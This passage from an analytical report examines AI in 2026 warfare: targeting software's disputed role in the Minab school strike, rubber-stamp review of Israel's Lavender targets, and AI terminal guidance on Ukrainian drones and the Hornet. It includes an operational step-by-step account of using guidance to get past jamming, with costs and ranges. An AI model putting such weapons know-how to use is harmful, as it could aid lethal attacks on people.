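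Legal responsibility doesn't depend on which explanation is right. Sarah Yager, Human Rights Watch's Washington director, says in *Iran* (2026) that the strike broke the laws of war and was more than "a blameless mistake". The UN mission saw grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. A general from outside CENTCOM submitted a first version of the military's investigation in April, but CENTCOM held on to it and lawmakers had still not seen it in July, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. The Pentagon had not released the investigation by late November. There is strong public evidence that the data were old and that nobody checked adequately, but too little to determine whether AI put the school on the list.

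Minab was the deadliest known case among many. Human Rights Activists News Agency, an American group, had recorded more than 1,700 civilian deaths by April, but nobody outside the military can tell how many resulted from software recommendations. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review each target, and so "mistakes will be made". Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it, is a plausible danger when a system produces targets faster than people can study them, but its extent in this war is unknown.

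### Israel's systems in Gaza

More direct testimony about hasty review comes from Gaza, where Israel used AI to recommend targets on a large scale before the Iran war. Its Gospel system proposed buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender identified people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Vision of Humanity summarises an investigation by the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call, which interviewed six intelligence officers. Lavender at one point listed 37,000 potential targets. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each, mainly to check that the person was male, and said that he had "zero value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Officially, an analyst had to judge each target valid before a more senior officer could confirm the strike.

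The comparison with Iran is limited because most of the targets CENTCOM describes are military sites, ships and weapons, whereas Lavender rated individual people by their resemblance to known militants. A launcher is easier to recognise than a fighter in civilian clothes, and misidentifying a person may lead to the bombing of a family home. But officers were formally in charge of every strike in both wars, and the Israeli testimony shows that requiring human approval offers little protection if the reviewer has no time or incentive to disagree.

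### An unfinished war

The war with Iran has not ended. Pakistan helped broker a ceasefire on 8 April, and in June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that was meant to halt the fighting, reopen the Strait of Hormuz and lead to a permanent settlement, including limits on Iran's nuclear programme. The Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* reports that the truce broke down two weeks later, when Washington blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and retaliated. By mid-July the fighting had intensified and the memorandum had collapsed, according to the Associated Press report *What remains of the Iran deal as fighting rages* (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026).

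In early December, talks were still stalled and the two sides were exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). The United States is blockading Iran's ports. Iran claims control of the strait, where drones and missiles still hit tankers, and the country's top security official calls its seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reports that American forces had destroyed two Iranian mine-laying drones within a week and guided more than 4,000 commercial ships through the strait in recent months.

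The air campaign's opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior commanders. CENTCOM counted more than 155 Iranian vessels damaged or destroyed by 6 April, and CSIS found that Iran's missile and drone launches fell rapidly after the first four days. Long War Journal's *How to assess America's 40 days of war against Iran* (2026) concludes that American forces degraded Iran's core military capabilities but did not fully achieve some of their stated objectives.

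Faster targeting may partly explain the fall in launches. Launchers can fire again or drive away, so finding and destroying them quickly could spare American troops and Gulf cities from attack. But Iran may also have been saving its missiles, and it kept what CSIS calls a "lingering launch capacity". In July Iran was adapting by firing fast, manoeuvrable missiles at American bases, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, July 18, 2026* (2026).

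Iran also attacked the computers behind the technology. Stanley told Congress that early in the war Iranian drones and missiles targeted commercial data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. He didn't say whether this slowed Maven down. Exercises had not tested this kind of response, and relying on data centres gives an enemy a few large, fixed targets whose loss could affect many units at once.

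By July American commanders were short of targets, and better software could not fix that. According to an Axios report cited by O'Connor, Cooper had warned the Pentagon and the White House that few designated targets were left in Iran. Analysts could presumably have found more buildings to bomb, but commanders had already struck most of those they considered important. Khamenei's son was leading the country, and Iran could still threaten shipping with occasional drones, mines and missiles. Ending that threat by force would mean finding almost every hidden launcher and small boat along a long coast, since a few are enough to frighten insurers and crews.

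Stanley nonetheless told lawmakers that it was no longer in question whether the technology works. It does appear to help fewer staff prepare strikes faster, a substantial advantage, but it did not decide the war. The United States used it throughout the most intense phase and still failed to get a settlement or secure free passage through the strait. It might have done worse without Maven, but there is little sign that any victory it won depended on the system.

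The result suggests that targeting software is not decisive, at least when a great power uses it to coerce a weaker state from the air. The war did not test Ferguson's claim about tens of thousands of AI-enabled drones a day, because the United States had only limited numbers of LUCAS, its new one-way attack drone. Faster targeting could matter more in a war that depends on hitting moving forces within hours, such as an invasion fleet on its way to Taiwan. In Iran, the main dispute is now over who controls the strait and on what terms, and American forces had struck most of the targets on their list before it reached that point.

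## AI-guided drones in the war in Ukraine

In the Iran war, AI was used mostly in headquarters, where Maven helped staff choose targets. In Ukraine, AI also guides the weapons themselves. Ukrainian forces install software that lets cheap attack drones fly the last part of their route without a pilot, and they use these drones against a large army that keeps changing its defences.

### How terminal guidance works

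Most attack drones at the front are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by radio while watching video from the drone's camera. Many fail close to the target. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable devices that jam the radio signal within 200 to 300 metres. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, and it can lag by two to three seconds, which makes a moving truck very hard to hit.

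With terminal guidance, a small onboard computer controls the drone's final approach. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar, describes how a pilot uses one common system, the VGI-9.

1. The pilot flies towards the target area and watches the strength of the radio link on the screen.
2. If jamming disrupts the link on the way, the pilot switches on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has passed through.
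3. The pilot finds a target on the video and locks on to it.
4. The software steers the drone into the target. If the link still works, the pilot can make small corrections.

In a similar system from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, one algorithm tracks the target and another flies the drone, while a neural network continually updates the moving target's outline. The module costs $50 to $100. Another product, ZIR, can lock onto a target from a kilometre away, well beyond the range of a portable jammer, and the drone can then keep flying even if its radio link is cut.

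A person still picks the target, so these drones are not lethal autonomous weapons by the Belfer Center group's definition. The software is also fairly crude. It usually gets the drone to a tank, but not necessarily to where its armour is thinnest.

### The hit rates

Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officers and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Several of them, from different units and companies, agreed that this kind of guidance raises the share of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Bondar summarizes this as making strikes three to four times more likely to succeed.

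The study's own numbers imply a larger gain. A unit needs five to ten drones for each hit at the lower hit rates and about 1.3 at the higher ones, an improvement of between 3.5 and 8 times. According to the study, one or two drones can also often do what used to take eight or nine, which suggests about a sixfold gain.

However, the gain depends largely on the pilot's skill. Bondar's interviewees said that highly skilled pilots already succeed 30–50% of the time, so a rise to 75% multiplies their success rate by only 1.5 to 2.5. Terminal guidance helps ordinary pilots most, and they can learn to use it in a day or less. For an army short of people, such quick training may matter as much as the hit rate.

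These figures are estimates from interviews, and some of the interviewees make the software. Bondar does not report a trial that compared similar launches with and without it. Units might also save their AI drones for better pilots or better weather, and people may disagree about what counts as a success.

The figures also call for caution because the software takes over only after the pilot has locked on to a target, so it can't prevent earlier failures, such as crashing on take-off or never finding a target. For 75% of all drones to succeed, at least 75% must get close enough to lock on. The figures are plausible if most failures happen in the last stretch, or if they cover only the drones that got that far.

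### From a better drone to a stronger force

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, but it built nearly 2 million drones that year. The effect on the whole fleet depends on how many drones carry the software:

average hit rate = share with AI × 75% + share without AI × 15%

The table uses the middle of each range from the interviews and treats every drone as an attack drone, which is a simplification.

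| Share of drones with AI guidance | Average hit rate | Hits compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 1 |
| 0.5% (10,000 of 2 million) | 15.3% | 1.02 |
| 10% | 21% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 45% | 3 |
| 100% | 75% | 5 |

The 10,000 drones would add about 6,000 hits to the 300,000 that the fleet would have scored anyway, an increase of about 2%. Soldiers using these drones would notice a big difference, but the effect across the whole front would be barely noticeable.

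Bondar thought Ukraine wanted at least half the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones*. The article called this "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power", but on these figures the increase would be threefold. A twelvefold increase is impossible without more drones, because even raising the hit rate from 15% to 100% would increase hits less than sevenfold.

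Ukraine produced more than 1.5 million FPV drones in 2024, according to Bondar's study. By 2025 it was producing 4.5 million a year, according to a study for the Australian Army by Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*. If AI guidance raises the hit rate from 15% to 75%, putting it on half the original fleet would add as many hits as tripling production without it. AI can still be the cheaper option. If an ordinary drone costs $500 and the guidance module adds $100, each hit costs about $3,300 without AI and $800 with it.

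AI guidance has spread since Bondar's study. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, reports that short-range FPV drones received it on a large scale in 2025 and longer-range drones in 2026. Axe contrasts this with the experience of Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who flew FPV drones in Ukraine until early 2025 and became disillusioned, partly because they were easy to jam. Without a figure for the share of the fleet that now carries the software, it is impossible to say which row of the table is most accurate.

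### The Hornet and Russia's supply roads

A fleet average counts every hit equally, so it can understate the value of the few drones that hit targets the others can't reach. The best example is the Hornet, a small American-made aeroplane that crashes into its target. Militarnyi's *American Hornet* puts its weight at about 15 kg, including up to 5 kg of payload. The Hornet has hit targets 160 km behind the front, while FPV drones reach a few dozen kilometres at most. Eric Schmidt founded the company that makes it, now called Perennial Autonomy. He also chaired the commission that in 2021 urged Washington to spend more on military AI.

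Ukraine fired more than 10,000 Hornets, about 110 a day, in the three months to early September 2026, and most of those strikes used AI guidance, according to *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). Both claims come from a single unnamed defence source. Outsiders can confirm far fewer strikes. RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026) counts 130 mid-range strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May. The researcher Clément Molin, cited in the newsletter Events in Ukraine, had located more than 1,000 mid-range strikes of all kinds since the start of the year. These counts are compatible with the larger one because they cover different periods, some drones miss, and Ukrainian units do not publish every video.

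It is also unclear how autonomous the Hornet is. The software finds and ranks possible targets and an operator approves one over a Starlink satellite link, according to the German newspaper Bild, as cited in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine deploys ex-Google CEO-backed AI Hornet drones against Russian logistics*. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Middle-strike operations* says that the Hornet and similar drones can operate autonomously in the final kilometres.

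Russian descriptions of the Hornet drone are no more consistent. In July the Russian drone designer Dmitry Kuzyakin said that the Americans had left both the choice of target and its destruction entirely to software (Фещук, 2026, *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet*, in English "Expert explains how American Hornet drones are guided"). In October he played down the drone's "smart AI" as preset algorithms for navigation and recognising objects (Lenta.ru, 2026, *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли*, in English "Myth of 'smart AI' in Ukraine's Hornet drone dispelled").

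*How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, published by Modern Ghana, reports that the Hornet's manufacturer did not answer journalists' questions about the piloting system. Ukraine may be using the drone both as a guided weapon that waits for approval to strike and as a lethal autonomous weapon that chooses a truck itself after losing its link. The difference matters for the treaty talks in Geneva.

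The effects on Russian supplies are easier to see. *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026), from the American think tank Institute for the Study of War, reports that in May Ukrainian drones began attacking fuel tankers and trucks more than 100 km behind the front, including on the highways that connect Russia with occupied Crimea. On 21 May the Russian-installed governor of Kherson restricted civilian trucks on one of these highways. RUSI's *Ukraine’s Logistics Targeting Raises Questions for Russia’s Rear Defences* reports long delays to military and civilian cargo. The Ukrainian analysis group Tochnyi, quoted in *Trench Art* (2026), noticed that Russian artillery was firing less as attacks on ammunition stores intensified. The two changes may have a common cause, but such attacks should leave the artillery with fewer shells to fire.

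AI is only part of the reason Ukraine's drones have been effective. Ukraine ordered five times as many mid-range weapons in 2026 as in 2025, according to Kyiv Post. It had also spent months destroying Russian radars and air defence systems. Justin Bronk, an analyst quoted in RUSI's *How Ukraine’s new drone tactics are causing chaos for the Russian army* (2026), says that attacks deep inside Russia forced it to move air defences away from the front. Hornets with the same software would have done less damage in smaller numbers or against better defences.

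Russia had already shown that a similar campaign doesn't depend on this kind of AI. In 2025 its elite drone unit, Rubikon, led attacks on Ukrainian supply routes. According to ISW's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*, Russian forces used weapons including drones controlled through fibre-optic cables, glide bombs and Geran attack drones. CEPA's *Ukraine’s Robot Warriors and a Behind-the-Lines Blitz* adds that Russia used satellite links to get round jamming, and large numbers of cheap Molniya drones. These attacks probably helped Russian troops take the city of Pokrovsk, though that took 22 months. According to The Insider's *Ukraine’s “middle strike”*, Ukraine's 2026 campaign is bringing it closer to parity with Russia in strikes on supplies.

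### Countermeasures and rivals to AI

The two sides have competed over jamming since the start of the war. Molloy, drawing on 38 interviews, reports that FPV drones used two main radio bands in 2023 but had spread across roughly 300 to 1,200 megahertz by 2025. Russian jammers then had to cover a much wider range, and neither side has enough jammers to protect the whole front. Newer radios also hop between frequencies.

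Fibre-optic control avoids radio by having the drone unroll a hair-thin glass cable, which carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone. Fibre-optic control is the closest rival to terminal guidance because it also defeats jamming, but without using AI.

| | Radio control | Fibre-optic control | Terminal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can jammers stop it? | Yes | No | Mainly before lock-on |
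| Who steers the final approach? | The pilot | The pilot | The software |
| What limits it? | Range and obstacles | Length and safety of the cable | Poor visibility, decoys and limited precision |

Armies will probably keep using both fibre-optic cables and AI terminal guidance. A cable gives a skilled pilot a clear picture until impact, which helps when flying through a doorway. Terminal guidance suits beginners and attacks on moving vehicles, and it works at distances where a cable would be impractical. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Hornet drone is now hunting Russian trucks on its own* reported growing Ukrainian use of fibre-optic drones in April 2026, when AI guidance was already common. This suggests that AI has not made cables obsolete.

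Defenders can also try to deceive the software. Both armies use inflatable tanks, fake guns and camouflage. According to Bondar's study, image recognition can detect tricks that fool people, but decoys remain one of the main unsolved problems. The study adds that developers must keep retraining their models on new footage. Both findings can be true because a model may recognise older decoys but miss new ones.

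Shooting the drones down also works, but Russia would have to do it along hundreds of kilometres of road. Militarnyi names interceptor drones, including the Russian Elka, as the best defence against the Hornet. RSIS notes that nets over a road are expensive and that drones get in through the gaps. Moving depots further back only makes the trucks drive further. RUSI finds that Russia has been slow to adapt and has brought back armoured trains, which Ukrainian drones have also attacked. NV's *Hornet vs Zebra AI drones hunt Russian transport* reports that a Ukrainian crew used a Hornet to destroy a Russian system that state television had just advertised as a defence against it.

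Russia could also copy the technology. Bondar's sources say that engineers can reproduce a drone's hardware within weeks, but encryption makes the software much harder to extract. Russian forces have captured a Hornet and taken it apart, but they lack the software that makes it work, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*. Breaking Defense reports that Russia put its own version of such software on its Lancet drone, then apparently dropped it. Most Ukrainian developers started from free, publicly available models, which Russian engineers can also download. The secret parts are the battlefield footage used for training and the skill needed to make a model run on a cheap chip, but Russia has plenty of its own footage.

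### Have drones transformed the war?

According to Molloy, small drones account for 60–70% of Russia's equipment losses and about 80% of battlefield casualties, and they supply 86% of the targeting data that Ukrainian commanders receive. The Institute for the Study of War describes a zone 15 to 25 km from the front in which drones can attack anyone who moves. Neither army can gather large forces within 30 km of the line, and Russian infantry often advance in groups of one to three.

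Those figures cover drones in general, many of which people still steer, so they don't show that AI changed the war. In December 2024, Ukraine carried out its first ground attack without infantry, near the village of Lyptsi, using dozens of armed ground vehicles and FPV drones. Operators controlled all of them remotely. The Lyutyi, the long-range drone behind as many as 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, still depended mainly on a human pilot for its final approach when Bondar wrote.

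Sceptics point out that drones partly replaced artillery when Ukraine ran short of shells. If a drone kills a soldier whom a shell would otherwise have killed, drones' share of casualties rises but the total does not. Much of the targeting data that drones collect also goes to the artillery, and Bondar's interviewees described using small drones to wear down the defences around a large target before the guns destroy it. But this doesn't explain why vehicles disappeared from the area behind the front, where artillery also threatened them but could rarely chase a single truck.

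Manpower is a second reason for doubt, because troops have to occupy the ground. Events in Ukraine quotes a commentator, O'Leary, who welcomed the attacks on Russian supplies but feared they would mean little unless Ukrainian troops could advance. OdishaBytes' *From Front Lines To Refineries* reports that analysts at RUSI and ISW also expect that mid-range strikes alone will not decide the war. Russia is short of soldiers too, and ISW cites Western officials who estimated that it lost about 9,000 more in January 2026 than it could replace. Drones inflicted many of those losses, so manpower is not really a separate explanation, although the same losses would have hurt Russia less if it had been recruiting faster.

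The third objection is that each side soon adapts. Rubikon's methods worked well by mid-2025, but Ukraine began hunting its operators in August and had greatly weakened it by early 2026. ISW expects Russia to find an answer to Ukraine's mid-range drones as well, though in May 2026 one Russian military blogger thought this was unlikely within six to twelve months. These leads are much shorter than Britain's with the Dreadnought, and both sides now have to plan for losing them.

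Changes in the front line up to the end of 2025 support the sceptics. Russia took about 4,600 square kilometres of Ukraine that year, up from 3,500 in 2024, according to figures in Hvylya's *Russia seized 1,780 square miles in 2025 and is still losing strategically* (2026), a summary of an article by the analyst Michael Kofman. Ukraine was making far more drones by then, but the large number of drones on both sides slowed both armies without stopping the stronger one's advance.

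Russia's advance slowed sharply in 2026. ISW calculates that Russian forces gained 2.9 square kilometres a day in the first four months, compared with 9.8 in the same months of 2025. Ukraine's army chief said they had taken about 1,700 square kilometres over the year by early December (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia took about 1,700 km² of Ukraine in 2026*), while Russia claims 6,500. Ukraine regained more than it lost in September and October, and ISW concluded that Russia had lost the initiative across the front as a whole (NV, 2026, *Russian forces lose initiative across most front sectors amid record October losses*).

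The Hornet probably arrived too late to explain the first part of this change. Aaj TV's *Ukrainian mid-range strikes deal double blow to Russia's war effort* reports that ISW dates the slowdown to October 2025 and attributes it to fortifications and terrain as well as mid-range strikes. Russian officials say they first saw Hornets in March 2026, and the attacks on the main highways began in May. Other mid-range drones were in use earlier, but the Atlantic Council found only about one filmed strike a day in the year from March 2025.

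ISW also credits better planning, a new corps structure and a shared digital map of the battlefield. In February 2026 SpaceX cut Russian forces off from Starlink, which disrupted their communications and made their drone crews easier to find. The Hornet probably helped keep the Russian advance slow and make Ukraine's autumn gains possible, but nobody knows how much it contributed, because so many other things changed within a few months.

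It is now hard to establish even which army is gaining ground. *Putin's Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026), citing ISW, reports a Russian net gain of just under 20 square kilometres that month. *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій* ("Ukraine's armed forces won back 88 km² in November"; Костенко, 2026) reports a Ukrainian net gain of 88 square kilometres. Such differences are not surprising, because small groups from both armies are intermingled and there is no continuous front line.

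According to *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (Jomini of the West, 2026), Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas has very likely run out of strength, but Ukraine made no gains in the last week of November. To retake much more ground, Ukraine would have to move infantry and vehicles forward, within reach of Russian drones.
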